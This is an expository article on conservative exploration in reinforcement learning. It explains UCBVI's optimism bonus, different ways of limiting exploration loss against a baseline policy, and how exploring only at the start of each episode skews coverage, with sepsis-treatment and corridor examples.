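# Exploration bias across episodes in reinforcement learning and the use of meta-episodes to correct it

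## What an optimistic learner needs from its data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, works out by trial and error how to make a sequence of decisions. To improve, it must explore by taking actions whose results are still uncertain. When each run of the task is one patient or one student, exploration puts that person at risk, so there is good reason to limit how much a single run contains. The learner then has to spread its exploration over many runs. It may experiment often early in treatment and almost never later on, and some of its errors may persist no matter how much more data it collects. As a remedy, *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proposes the *meta-episode*, a group of real runs whose exploratory pieces join into one full-length run. The reason for wanting a full-length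 run of exploration depends on how the learner uses its data.

### States, values and regret

Sepsis, the body's acute response to an infection, can damage organs and kill. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. Xu and colleagues use sepsis treatment as a test case. A simplified version with invented numbers is enough for the definitions.

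The patient's recorded condition is the *state*. Suppose the hospital distinguishes 50 states. In each one, the learner picks one of four *actions*: give fluids, raise the vasopressor, taper it, or stop it. The patient then moves to a new state. This *transition* is partly random, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each step also gives a *reward* R(s, a) between 0 and 1, which is higher when the patient is doing better. One patient's treatment from start to finish is an *episode*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, H, which is 10 here. This setup is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the patient reached that state.

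A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state at every step. Its value function V is the total reward to expect from a given state and step until the end of the episode, if the learner follows the policy throughout. Its Q function answers a slightly different question: what total to expect if the learner takes some particular action now and follows the policy afterwards. The two fit together in one equation:

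Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states and V belongs to the following step.

Suppose a patient is at step 8 in a state called "recovering", with two more decisions to come. The reward for the present step is 0.2. If the learner stops the vasopressor, the patient becomes stable with probability 0.7 and otherwise relapses. The expected future reward is 1.8 for a stable patient and 0.4 for one who relapses, so Q for stopping is 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.58. If tapering makes the two outcomes equally likely, its Q is 1.3. A policy that tapers here therefore has V = 1.3 in this state, and stopping the drug would be better.

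*Regret* is the total reward lost, over all episodes, compared with always acting optimally. Each episode adds the best possible value of its starting state minus the value of the policy the learner followed. If regret grows in proportion to the number of patients, the ten-thousandth patient loses about as much as the tenth did. If it grows with the square root of that number, four times as many patients bring only twice the regret, and the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero.

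### Optimism, and the bonus in UCBVI

The learner does not know P at the start. If it estimates the probabilities from past patients and plans as though the estimates were exact, the effect of an unlucky start can last forever. Suppose the learner has stopped the vasopressor in the recovering state once, and that patient relapsed. The estimated chance of relapse is now 100 per cent, the estimated Q for stopping is 0.6, and tapering looks better at 1.3. A learner that trusts these figures never stops the drug again, so it never finds out that they are wrong. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, name this as one of the main obstacles to efficient learning, because the agent avoids states whose values it has underestimated and so doesn't make the visits that would correct them.

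Occasional random actions are of limited help because they rarely reach rewards deep in an episode. Belomestny and colleagues give the example of a chain of states in which the learner starts at one end and only the other end gives a reward. With all its estimates at zero, the learner moves left and right at random, and the expected number of episodes before it first reaches the reward roughly doubles with each state added to the chain.

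The standard approach is optimism, which means giving every uncertain action the highest value the data still allow and acting on those values. The *optimistic policy* is the policy that is best under these values. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Xu and colleagues build on. Before each episode, the algorithm counts how often the learner has taken each action in each state (N) and how often each next state followed. It divides the second count by the first to estimate P. It then plans backwards from the last step to step 1. An action's value, Q, is its reward, plus the average value of the next state under the estimated P, plus a bonus for uncertainty. At the last step, the next-state term is zero because the episode ends there. The algorithm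 caps every value at H, the highest total reward possible in an episode, and assigns H to any action the learner has not yet tried in that state. During the episode, the learner takes the action with the highest Q in its current state, and afterwards it updates the counts.

In the simpler of the two published versions, the bonus is 7HL/√N. L is ln(5SAT/δ), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of steps over all episodes, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Only the factor 1/√N changes as data come in. It is 1 after one visit, 0.1 after a hundred, and 0.01 after ten thousand, so each tenfold reduction in the bonus requires a hundred times as many visits.

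The constants are large. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, reduced the 7 to a 2, with a slightly larger logarithm. For 10,000 sepsis patients and δ = 0.05, the formulas give:

| Visits (N) | 1/√N | Original bonus, 7HL/√N | Tighter bonus, 2HL/√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,499 | 474 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 150 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 4.7 |

The total reward in an episode is at most 10. The original bonus exceeds 10 until a state-action pair has been visited about 22,500 times, and the tighter one until about 2,250. But 10,000 patients with ten decisions each provide only 500 visits per pair on average, so in a hospital of this size the simple version would barely begin to tell good actions from bad. In experiments by Drago and colleagues on random tasks with only three states and three actions, regret under the simple bonus also began to flatten only at a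 million episodes. The second version of UCBVI did far better. It bases the bonus on how much the value of the next state actually varies, while the simple version uses the worst case.

One newer algorithm, MVP, achieves the best possible growth rate of regret for runs of any length, whereas UCBVI does so only once the number of steps is large. But Drago and colleagues found that MVP's larger constants made it perform poorly in practice, and UCBVI remains a common reference point. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a UCBVI variant with a larger bonus, which keeps exploration going in later episodes. This allows a bound on the probability of very high regret, but average regret is somewhat higher.

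### Why the optimistic policy has to run to the end

Nearly all optimistic values are wrong early in learning, but they are useful because acting on them exposes the error. In a variant of the example, stopping the vasopressor in the recovering state is a bad choice, and patients reach this state only late in treatment. After one trial, the action's value is still at the ceiling. Backward planning passes this value to earlier steps, so the optimistic policy at step 1 already prefers whatever leads to the recovering state. If the policy runs to the end, the learner reaches that state, stops the drug, and records relapses. The relapses lower the action's value, which removes the reason for the choices made at step 1.

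Now suppose that at step 5 a *baseline policy*, the hospital's trusted way of choosing treatment, takes over to protect the patient. The baseline tapers the drug, so the learner collects more data on tapering while the count for stopping the drug stays at one. The next patient's treatment therefore begins with the same mistaken plan.

The regret proof of Azar and colleagues contains this dependence. With high probability, the optimistic values are at least as high as the true optimal ones, so the loss in an episode is no larger than the gap between the optimistic value of the starting state and the optimistic policy's true value there. The proof expands this gap one step at a time into the bonus for the current state and action, an estimation error of similar size, some noise that averages out, and the gap at the next state. Over the whole episode, the loss is therefore bounded, up to a constant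 factor, by the sum of bonuses *along the path that the optimistic policy takes*. Belomestny and colleagues present the underlying identity as the simulation lemma. Under this lemma, the difference between a policy's value in the true process and in an estimated one is the sum of the model's errors at the states the policy visits in the true process, each weighted by how much the error matters for later reward.

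The bonuses shrink because every bonus in the sum belongs to a pair that the learner has just visited, so each time the proof adds a bonus for a pair, that pair's count goes up by one. The total for one pair is then proportional to 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 and so on, and the first N terms of this series add up to less than 2√N. For 10,000 episodes that is less than 200. If the optimistic plan relies on the pair in all 10,000 episodes but the learner never visits it again after the first time, every term is 1 and the sum is 10,000. The bound then grows in proportion to the number of episodes and is too loose to rule out any outcome.

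Interruptions do this much damage when they always remove the same visits. If a quarter of the visits still took place, evenly spread over time, the sum would come to about 400, twice the normal figure, and learning would be slower but would still succeed. Azar and colleagues pool the counts over all steps, so a visit at step 2 is worth as much as one at step 8, and the pairs at risk are those the learner can reach only late. Xu and colleagues accordingly say that UCBVI's guarantee requires its policy to run for the entire horizon, "or at least for extended periods of time", and that using it only at the start of each episode biases the parts of the state space in which it operates. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes the learners with the best possible regret as computing an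 upper confidence bound on each action's value and following the policy that maximises it in each step.

### Coverage bias and estimation bias

"Bias" has two meanings in this literature, and data can have either kind without the other. *Coverage bias* means that the learner explores a different mix of states and actions than it would by running the optimistic policy for whole episodes. *Estimation bias* is a systematic error in an average.

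Estimation bias is easiest to see in a bandit, a task with a single state and a single decision per episode. Nie, Tian and colleagues proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) that when a procedure favours options that have done well so far, the average observed for each option tends to fall below its true mean. In one of their examples, two treatments each cure half of all patients. The first patient gets treatment A and the second gets B. The third gets whichever did better, or A if they tie.

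- With probability 1/2, A cures its first patient. A is used again, and its expected average is 0.75.
- With probability 1/4, both treatments fail. A is used again, and its expected average is 0.25.
- With probability 1/4, A fails and B succeeds. A gets no second patient, and its average stays at 0.

The expected average for A is 0.4375, although the true cure rate is 0.5. This is because A is given to more patients after good early results, which tends to pull a high average back down, while a low average after bad early results is left uncorrected. Averages can also be biased upwards. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) showed in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that this happens when researchers stop a trial because results look good, or report only the option that came out best.

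Yet each patient in this example who gets A has an even chance of a cure. Shin and colleagues show that the expected number of successes equals the true rate times the expected number of trials. Here A has 0.875 expected cures in 1.75 expected trials, a ratio of exactly one half. The bias comes from dividing by a number of trials that depends on the results.

The same holds for transitions in a longer task. If the learner stops the drug for a patient in the recovering state, the chance of relapse is the same whether the optimistic policy or the baseline chose the first seven treatments. This is the Markov assumption again, and it fails if the baseline's patients arrive in the same recorded state but are sicker in some way that nobody measured, because their chance of relapse then differs. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, Madhow, Qiao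 and colleagues (2023) picture one roll of tape for each combination of step, state and action, already printed with independent draws of the next state. Each visit to a combination reads the next entry on its roll and advances it. The learner's choices can depend on earlier patients in any way, but they determine only how far each roll advances.

Optimistic algorithms cope with estimation bias in the same way. Their confidence bounds hold for every possible number of samples at once, so the true value lies within the bonus whenever the learner stops sampling. This requires a larger logarithm in the bonus. The estimated probabilities and estimated values complicate the argument because they come from the same data and are not independent. Azar and colleagues address this by applying the bound to the true optimal values, which are fixed, and controlling the remainder separately.

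An optimistic learner needs enough visits to each combination of step, state and action, as well as unbiased samples. Madhow and colleagues show that the error in estimating a policy's value is mainly a sum over these combinations. Each term is the probability that the policy reaches the combination, times the spread of what may follow, divided by the square root of the number of visits. Reducing the visits to one combination from 400 to 4 therefore makes its term ten times larger, even if the four samples are unbiased. A larger exploration bonus doesn't solve this, because although it makes the neglected action more attractive in the plan, the learner never takes that action if another policy has always taken over before the episode reaches that state.

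## Choosing what the limit on exploration protects

How the limit on exploration counts losses determines whether the baseline policy ever has to take over mid-treatment. A hospital could limit the total loss over all its patients so far, the expected loss for each patient, or the loss that builds up decision by decision within one patient's treatment. If it limits only the total, the learner can still run the optimistic policy from start to finish for some patients. A limit on each patient's loss often rules this out.

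### Three ways to count the loss

Let B be the total reward to expect from an episode under the baseline policy, and Vₖ the total to expect under whatever policy the learner follows in episode k. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, limit the running total. After every episode k, the learner must satisfy

V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₖ ≥ (1 − α) · k · B,

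where α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may lose. With α = 0.1, the learner must always have at least 90 per cent of what the baseline would have earned over the same episodes.

Li and colleagues apply the limit to each episode separately:

Vₖ ≥ B − κ for every k.

Here κ is the largest expected loss in any one episode. The condition must hold in all episodes simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

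Xu and colleagues count single decisions. Let V and Q be the baseline's own value functions. If the learner takes action a in state s and the baseline handles the rest of the episode, the expected loss is V(s) − Q(s, a). The *reward deficit* after t steps is the running sum of these losses,

zₜ = Σ max{V(s_τ) − Q(s_τ, a_τ), 0}, for τ = 1 to t,

and it must stay at or below the *exploration budget*, η, at every step of every episode, again with high probability.

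Without the maximum, each term in this sum equals on average V at the current step, minus the reward, minus V at the next step, by the definition of Q. Over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel, leaving B minus the rewards the learner collected. The average of this over all patients is B − Vₖ. The condition of Li and colleagues therefore limits the average of the sum without the maximum, with κ in place of η. Xu and colleagues discuss this weaker version and reject it because it lets a learner make up for an early loss later in the episode.

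The maximum with zero stops later gains from offsetting earlier losses. Suppose that at step 3 the learner raises the vasopressor, an action worth 0.5 less than the baseline's choice. At step 8 the patient is in the recovering state, where the baseline would taper the drug (V = 1.3) and the learner stops it (Q = 1.58). The difference is −0.28, which would reduce a plain sum from 0.5 to 0.22. The maximum replaces −0.28 with zero, so the deficit stays at 0.5. If η is 0.4, the learner exceeds the limit at step 3 and stays over it whatever happens later. This is often the right way to count for patients, because good treatment at step 8 doesn't undo organ damage from step 3.

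The deficit also depends on the actual patient's path, while Vₖ averages over all the paths a patient might have taken. The table shows how much this matters, assuming a baseline that earns a reward of 10 per episode, with α = 0.1, κ = 1 and η = 1.

| Case | Limit on the running total | Limit on each episode | Limit on the reward deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine baseline episodes, then one that earns nothing | Kept | Broken | Broken |
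| One patient in twenty reaches a rare state, where the learner's action costs 8 | Kept | Kept (average loss 0.4) | Broken for that patient |
| Every patient loses 2 early and gains 2 later | Kept | Kept | Broken |

All three limits concern expected values, so a patient can still relapse through bad luck after a decision with no deficit. Garcelon and colleagues considered limiting the rewards the learner actually receives, but found such a limit impossible to guarantee because even the optimal policy sometimes has an unlucky run. An allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of the number of steps, making the limit steadily looser. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does limit actual rewards, for applications in health care and investment. However, it assumes the learner can always fall back on a default option whose reward is constant and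 known, and no sepsis treatment has such a reward.

### Saving with the baseline, spending on exploration

The limit on the running total comes from work on bandits. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new content for its website but can't afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its current revenue at any time. Each time the company shows its current page, the default, it earns the full amount. The limit requires only 90 per cent, so the difference counts as savings, which the company can spend on testing a page that may earn less.

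If the baseline earns a reward of 10 per episode, each baseline episode leaves a surplus of 1 over the required 9. An exploratory episode that earns nothing falls 9 short, so offsetting it takes the surplus from nine baseline episodes. The total after those ten episodes is 90, exactly 90 per cent of what the baseline would have earned. An exploratory episode that earns 5 uses the surplus from four baseline episodes, and one that earns 9 or more uses none.

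Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, has to assume the worst case at first. In each round it finds the option with the highest optimistic value. It then calculates what the savings would be if this option, and every other option it has tried, earned only the lowest average that the data allow. If the result is zero or more, it tries the option. Otherwise it plays the default. The lowest possible average for an untried option is zero, so in this example the first experiment comes in round ten. Later experiments need less saving because the lowest averages that the data allow rise as more data come in.

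A cruder method, BudgetFirst, plays the default until its savings would cover the worst-case loss from all later exploration, then explores freely. This multiplies the regret bound by a factor that grows as α shrinks. Conservative UCB adds to the usual bound a term that also grows as α shrinks but depends only logarithmically on the number of rounds. Wu and colleagues proved that some added regret is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the limit applies only to the final total. In practice, it still matters when the limit applies. In their simulations, an algorithm that had to meet the limit only in the last round had very low average regret because it could explore early, but it broke the limit in the early rounds.

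*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to tasks in which the available actions, and the baseline's choice among them, change from round to round. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) extends it to the case where a manager checks the total only every few days, and shows that the limit affects regret less as the checks become less frequent.

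### From single decisions to whole policies

Saving is harder when actions change the state. An action can be harmless in itself and still lead to a state from which even the baseline does badly. In a task that runs on without end, a learner that returns to the baseline may therefore save nothing for some time. Garcelon and colleagues nevertheless start with this case. Their algorithm, CUCRL2, divides time into phases and chooses one policy for each phase:

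1. From all the data so far, it estimates the rewards and transition probabilities, with a range of plausible values around each.
2. It finds the optimistic policy, which here means the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any plausible model.
3. It calculates the lowest long-run average that this same policy could have in any plausible model.
4. It adds up these pessimistic figures for the coming phase and all earlier optimistic ones, together with the known reward of the baseline phases. It makes a deduction because a phase may begin in a bad state, and compares the total with what the limit requires.
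5. If the total is high enough, it follows the optimistic policy for the whole phase. Otherwise it follows the baseline for the whole phase.

A phase ends when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, or when the phase is one step longer than the previous one. The check in step 4 needs the length rule because it requires a limit, known in advance, on how long a bad policy could run.

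Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on an inventory problem. A manager with room for six items decides each month how many to order before knowing the demand. Orders and storage cost money, and sales bring it in. The baseline restocks to a target of four items and earns an average reward of 0.565 per step, while the best policy earns 0.603. Results were averaged over 100 runs of 70,000 steps. CUCRL2 first followed the baseline and lost reward at the same rate, then mixed in optimistic phases, and eventually behaved like UCRL2, the same algorithm without the limit. This happened sooner when α was larger. CUCRL2 kept to the limit at every α tested, while UCRL2 often broke it during the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

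In a harder test, which involved maintaining a machine with several components, UCRL2 broke the limit 53 per cent of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete breakdowns. CUCRL2 again never broke the limit, although α was only 0.001. In the inventory experiment, however, Garcelon and colleagues re-evaluated all past policies with the latest data before each check. This gives a better estimate of the savings, but their regret proof doesn't cover the re-evaluation.

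The check is much simpler when the task comes in episodes of fixed length, because each episode starts afresh. For this case, Garcelon and colleagues adapted UCBVI into an algorithm called CUCBVI. Before each episode, it computes the optimistic policy as usual. It then evaluates this policy again with the exploration bonus subtracted from the reward instead of added, which gives a value that is very probably no higher than the true one. The algorithm adds up these low values for all the optimistic episodes, including the one about to start, and adds B for every baseline episode. If the sum is at least (1 − α) · k · B, the optimistic policy runs for the whole episode; otherwise, the baseline does.

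The number of baseline episodes CUCBVI needs grows logarithmically, while the bound on CUCRL2's baseline steps grows with the square root of time. Garcelon and colleagues ran CUCBVI on a small grid with a goal and a pit, with ten steps per episode and α = 0.05. Plain UCBVI broke the limit 83 per cent of the time in the first 300 episodes.

### What the limit must cost

Li and colleagues cite a lower bound that Yang and colleagues proved in 2022 for limits on the running total. Over K episodes, the worst-case regret of any learner that keeps to the limit is at least of the order of

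√(H³SAK) + H³SA · Δ / (κ(κ + Δ)).

Here Δ is the amount by which the baseline falls short of the best policy in each episode, and κ is the average loss per episode that the limit permits, which is αB in the notation of Garcelon and colleagues. The square-root term is the regret from learning without any limit. The other term is the regret added by the limit, which arises because the learner must save up permitted loss before it can explore.

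If c² = H³SA, then for any learner there is some task in which m exploratory episodes lose roughly c√m or more compared with the best policy. The limit allows a loss of κ + Δ in each of these episodes, since the baseline loses Δ and the learner may lose κ more. Savings have to cover the rest, c√m − (κ + Δ)m. This is largest when m = c²/(4(κ + Δ)²), where it equals c²/(4(κ + Δ)). A baseline episode saves κ, so the learner needs about c²/(4κ(κ + Δ)) of them, and each adds Δ to the regret. The total, c²Δ/(4κ(κ + Δ)), matches the extra regret caused by the limit, apart from the factor of 4.

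This added regret doesn't depend on K, so its share of the total regret shrinks as episodes accumulate. It is zero if the baseline is optimal. If the baseline falls short of optimal by 1, reducing κ from 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies the added regret by 2.4.

The bound also holds for a limit on each episode, because a learner that never loses more than κ in one episode can't lose more than κ on average. Protecting every episode need not add much more loss than protecting the total. In the upper bounds for StepMix and EpsMix, the algorithms of Li and colleagues, the loss added by caution is larger by a factor of 1 + Δ/κ, ignoring logarithms. That factor is 3 when Δ = 1 and κ = 0.5.

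### The tenth patient

CUCBVI avoids coverage bias when it explores, because each exploratory episode is a complete run of the optimistic policy. But if the episodes are patients, nine of them receive the usual treatment and the tenth bears the whole loss from exploration, with no benefit from the other nine's good results. A firm that manages stock has no reason to object to this, since all its gains and losses go into one account.

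Xu and colleagues' main criticism of earlier work is that a limit on the average still allows a learner to concentrate its exploration on one episode, and that the existing algorithms do this. In their sepsis simulation, CUCBVI broke the limit on the reward deficit considerably more often than their own method. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. A good average over many walks is little help if the robot damages itself on one of them.

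When the limit applies to each episode separately, giving earlier patients the baseline treatment doesn't let the learner explore more with the next one, who starts with the same κ or η. In a bandit, the learner must then reject any option it can't yet show to be good enough. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses such a limit, requiring the chosen action's expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. When an episode has many steps, the learner can instead explore for part of it and switch to the baseline before reaching the limit.

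### A baseline that improves with the data

The designer must also choose the baseline policy. Garcelon and colleagues fix it at the start. They assume it is a policy that a company already uses, so what it earns is known from past records. Xu and colleagues re-estimate the baseline after every episode from all the data so far. They plan as UCBVI does, but subtract the bonus from each reward instead of adding it, and take the policy that is best under the resulting pessimistic values. An action that has done well only once or twice therefore gets little credit. Once there is enough data to establish that a treatment works, the learner must use it or something only slightly worse.

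The limit therefore tightens as knowledge grows. Suppose the hospital's policy is to taper the vasopressor in the recovering state, which has a value of 1.3. Measured against this policy, tapering has no deficit, and an action worth 1.1 has a deficit of 0.2. Later the data show that stopping the drug is worth 1.58, so the re-estimated baseline policy is to stop it. If nothing else has changed, tapering now has a deficit of 0.28 and the other action has a deficit of 0.48. With η = 0.4, the learner can no longer try that other action.

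Wu and colleagues note that better knowledge can also improve the fallback. When exploration is too risky, their learner could choose the option with the highest lower bound on reward instead of the original default, while the limit still refers to the default's reward. Each fallback then builds up more reward above the limit, so the learner can explore sooner. They expect only a modest gain, at most a constant factor in the regret. A better fallback makes a fixed limit easier to meet, but the re-estimated baseline of Xu and colleagues is also the standard of comparison, so raising it tightens the limit as well.

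When the limit applies to the reward deficit, a fixed baseline can permanently rule out the optimal policy. Q is calculated as if the baseline takes over after the present action, but some good treatments consist of two departures from the baseline, and the first is harmful unless the second follows. For example, withholding fluids at step 7 might help only if the learner also stops the vasopressor at step 8. The first decision then has a deficit even if the optimal policy would make it, and the limit forbids it if the deficit exceeds η. This can't happen with a limit on expected reward per episode or on the running total, because the optimal policy's expected reward is at least as high as the baseline's. Re-estimating the baseline can remove the problem, because once the baseline includes stopping the vasopressor at step 8, withholding fluids at step 7 no longer counts as a loss.

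But a baseline estimated from a handful of patients may be much worse than the hospital's existing practice, in which case staying close to it does not protect patients. The published algorithm of Xu and colleagues risks this early on because it starts with an empty record. Li and colleagues show, for their own limit, that a baseline learned from past records can give similar guarantees if there are enough records. A hospital could also use the rule that Wu and colleagues suggest for the fallback, and keep its existing policy as the baseline until the pessimistic value of the re-estimated one is higher.

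## How exploring only at the start of each episode distorts the data

A learner that has to keep within a limit in every episode needs a rule for when to explore and when to let the baseline take over. If it follows the obvious rule and explores from step 1 for as long as the limit allows, it may never explore the states that come late in an episode. The first version of *Safely Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xu et al., 2021) rejects the rule for this reason, saying it "can lead to biased exploration".

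### The explore-first rule

Before each episode, the learner computes the optimistic policy from all the data so far and sets the reward deficit to zero. It then repeats the same check before every decision:

1. If the deficit is at or below a threshold, the learner takes the optimistic policy's action and adds its loss to the deficit.
2. If the deficit has passed the threshold, the baseline makes this decision and all the remaining ones. These add nothing to the deficit.

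The threshold has to be lower than the budget η because the learner checks the deficit before it acts. Suppose η is 0.8 and no single action can add more than 0.4 to the deficit. With a threshold of 0.4, the last exploratory action starts from a deficit of at most 0.4, so the deficit never exceeds 0.8.

The rule keeps exploration within the limit and spreads it across all episodes, so no single patient bears all of it. But the learner uses up its exploration allowance on the first few decisions of every episode.

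### A corridor with an untried action

An example task has a horizon of 5. At the start, the learner can turn into a side room, as the baseline does, or walk into a corridor of three states. In each corridor state, it can again turn into a side room or walk on. Walking earns no reward and always leads to the next state. The third corridor state also has a door that the learner has never opened.

The baseline always turns off. From the start this earns 1.0 on average, and from the three corridor states it earns 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The average of 1.0 includes occasional episodes in which the baseline enters the second corridor state by accident. Earlier data give accurate estimates of all these values, and only the door's value is uncertain. Because UCBVI assigns the highest possible value, 5, to an untried action, the optimistic policy is to walk to the end of the corridor and open the door.

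With a budget of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.4, each episode goes as follows:

- **Step 1, at the start.** The deficit is 0, so the learner walks on. Turning off was worth 1.0, and the baseline would earn 0.7 from the next state. The deficit rises to 0.3.
- **Step 2, in the first corridor state.** The deficit is below 0.4, so the learner walks on again. It gives up 0.7 for 0.4, and the deficit rises to 0.6.
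- **Step 3, in the second corridor state.** The deficit has passed 0.4. The baseline takes over, turns off, and earns 0.4.

The learner has earned 0.4 where the baseline would have earned 1.0. This loss of 0.6 is within its limit of 0.8, but it has learned nothing about the door. The next episode begins with the same optimistic plan and ends in the same place. After 1,000 episodes the learner has earned 600 less than the baseline, and after 10,000 it has earned 6,000 less.

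The regret also depends on what is behind the door. If the door is worth 0, the best policy is to turn off at the start, and the learner's regret is 0.6 per episode. If it is worth 2, the best policy is to walk to the door and open it, and the regret is 1.6 per episode. In both cases, the total regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The table compares the rule with two simpler ones over 1,000 episodes. The figures for the optimistic policy include an assumed exploration bonus of 5/√N for opening the door, but leave out the bonuses on the well-known actions.

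| Rule | Regret if the door is worth 0 | Regret if the door is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline in every episode | 0 | 1,000 |
| Explore-first | 600 | 1,600 |
| Optimistic policy to the end of every episode | About 25 | 0 |

A learner that runs the optimistic policy to the end opens a worthless door about 25 times, losing 1.0 each time, before the bonus falls to 1.0 and turning off at the start looks at least as good. It exceeds the limit in those episodes because it has already lost 0.9 by the time it reaches the door. The explore-first learner stays within the limit but does worst in both columns, because it takes the losses from most of the walk without getting the information that would justify them.

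Always following the baseline would at least have saved the 600. The loss comes from the order of the two policies. Li and colleagues' algorithm can follow the baseline first and the optimistic policy afterwards. They use the fact that starting with the baseline and finishing with the optimal policy is never worse than following the baseline alone. The reverse order lacks this guarantee. Even if the door is worth 2 and the learner knows it, following the optimal policy for two steps and then the baseline earns only 0.4.

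### Why more data do not correct the plan

After 1,000 episodes, the learner has 1,000 new records of turning off in the second corridor state. The optimistic policy would never take this action there, and the baseline on its own would seldom reach that state. The estimate for this action becomes very precise, but it doesn't help the learner decide whether to open the door, which still has its original value of 5.

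Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) point out more generally, in *When should agents explore?*, that switching policies within an episode can take the learner to parts of the state space that neither policy would reach if it ran from the beginning. They consider this a benefit for exploration, though possibly a difficulty for learning. In the corridor, it brings no benefit because the extra visits go to a state where the baseline immediately takes control.

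Re-estimating the baseline, as Xu and colleagues do, doesn't help either. With no data on the door, the re-estimated baseline still leaves the corridor at its third state for a known reward of 0.1. The optimistic plan also stays the same, since nothing has lowered the door's estimated value.

A learner can get stuck in a similar way without any fallback. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes a cautious learner that chooses between a safe action, which reveals nothing, and an exploratory one, which would reveal how the environment works. The learner judges each policy by how well it does in the less favourable environments that it still considers possible. If it picks the safe action, its beliefs stay the same, so it picks the safe action again. The paper calls this a "self-confirming trap". This learner's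 plan avoids the informative action, whereas the learner in the corridor plans to take it but is always interrupted first.

An optimistic learner would not leave such a gap if it ran without interruption. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) analyses a learner of this kind. After enough episodes, the only states whose actions it has not fully explored are ones that every policy is unlikely to reach. Walking on three times always leads to the third corridor state, so that state remains unexplored only because the baseline takes over at step 3.

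### When the bias cures itself

Exploration that begins shallow can become deeper as the learner collects data. In practice the learner doesn't know the true loss from an action, so to stay within the limit with high probability, it has to assume the largest loss consistent with the data so far. A nearly harmless action can therefore use up much of the allowed loss at first, and less as the data accumulate.

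If each step of walking in the corridor instead earns 0.25, walking on from the start is worth 0.25 + 0.7 = 0.95, against 1.0 for the baseline, so the true loss is only 0.05. The same holds for the next two steps. After N trials of a step, the learner assigns it a loss of 0.05 + 0.35/√N, which is 0.40 when it has tried the step only once and has not yet learned its reward or where it leads.

| Episode | Deficit charged at the second corridor state | Deficit charged at the third corridor state | Result |
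|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Not reached | Baseline takes over in the second state |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.79 | Baseline takes over in the third state |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | Learner opens the door |

In the first episode, two steps each add 0.40 to the deficit, bringing it to 0.80, and the baseline takes over. By the sixth episode, each of these steps adds only 0.19, so the learner can continue from the second corridor state for the first time. That third step is still uncertain and adds 0.40. By the twentieth episode, all three steps together add just under 0.40, and the learner opens the door. The early interruptions delayed learning by 19 episodes but did no lasting harm.

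In the original corridor, the true loss is 0.3 per step. More data can remove the uncertainty from the charge but can't reduce the loss itself, so the deficit at the second corridor state never falls below 0.6. With a threshold of 0.4, the baseline takes over there in every episode. If the optimistic plan always starts from the same place and takes the same route, the bias lasts whenever the true losses on the way to an untried action add up to more than the threshold.

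If the losses on the way come to more than 0.4 but less than 0.8, the reserve stops the learner, and a less cautious fallback rule might let it continue. If they exceed the whole budget, no fallback rule can help a learner that begins exploring at step 1. This happens in the original corridor, where the learner loses 0.9 of reward on the way to the door. To allow for a worthless door as well, the budget would have to be 1.0, which is everything the baseline earns in an episode. The present rule, which keeps half the budget in reserve, would need a budget of 1.8.

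Some variation in the task can let the learner explore states that it usually reaches too late. A hospital may admit some patients who are already in a state that others reach only late in treatment. The learner then meets this state with a deficit of zero and can explore there. Random transitions within an episode can have the same effect. If walking on from the start occasionally carried the learner straight to the third corridor state, it would arrive with a deficit of 0.3 and could open the door. Learning continues even when such events are rare, but it is slow.

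The baseline sometimes slips into the second corridor state by accident, which offers another way to explore. It arrives there without a deficit, so a learner that began exploring at that point would add only 0.3 to its deficit by walking on and at most 0.1 more by opening the door, well within its budget. The explore-first learner never gets this chance because it always leaves the baseline's route at step 1. A workshop abstract from the same project, by Xu, Xu and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, instead describes a learner that explores at different points in different episodes, so it can resume exploring where an earlier episode left off.

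Holding back part of the budget for later steps of the same episode is simpler and works in some applications. In *Online Uniform Sampling*, Liu, Gan and colleagues (2024) study phone apps that send supportive messages at moments of risk, for example when someone who has given up smoking is likely to relapse. Too many messages tire the user, so the app has a daily budget, but the number of risk moments in a day isn't known in advance. If the app sends messages too freely in the morning, it may have none left for the evening. If it sends too few, part of the budget goes unused. Their algorithm starts with a high probability of sending a message and lowers it in stages as more moments of risk occur.

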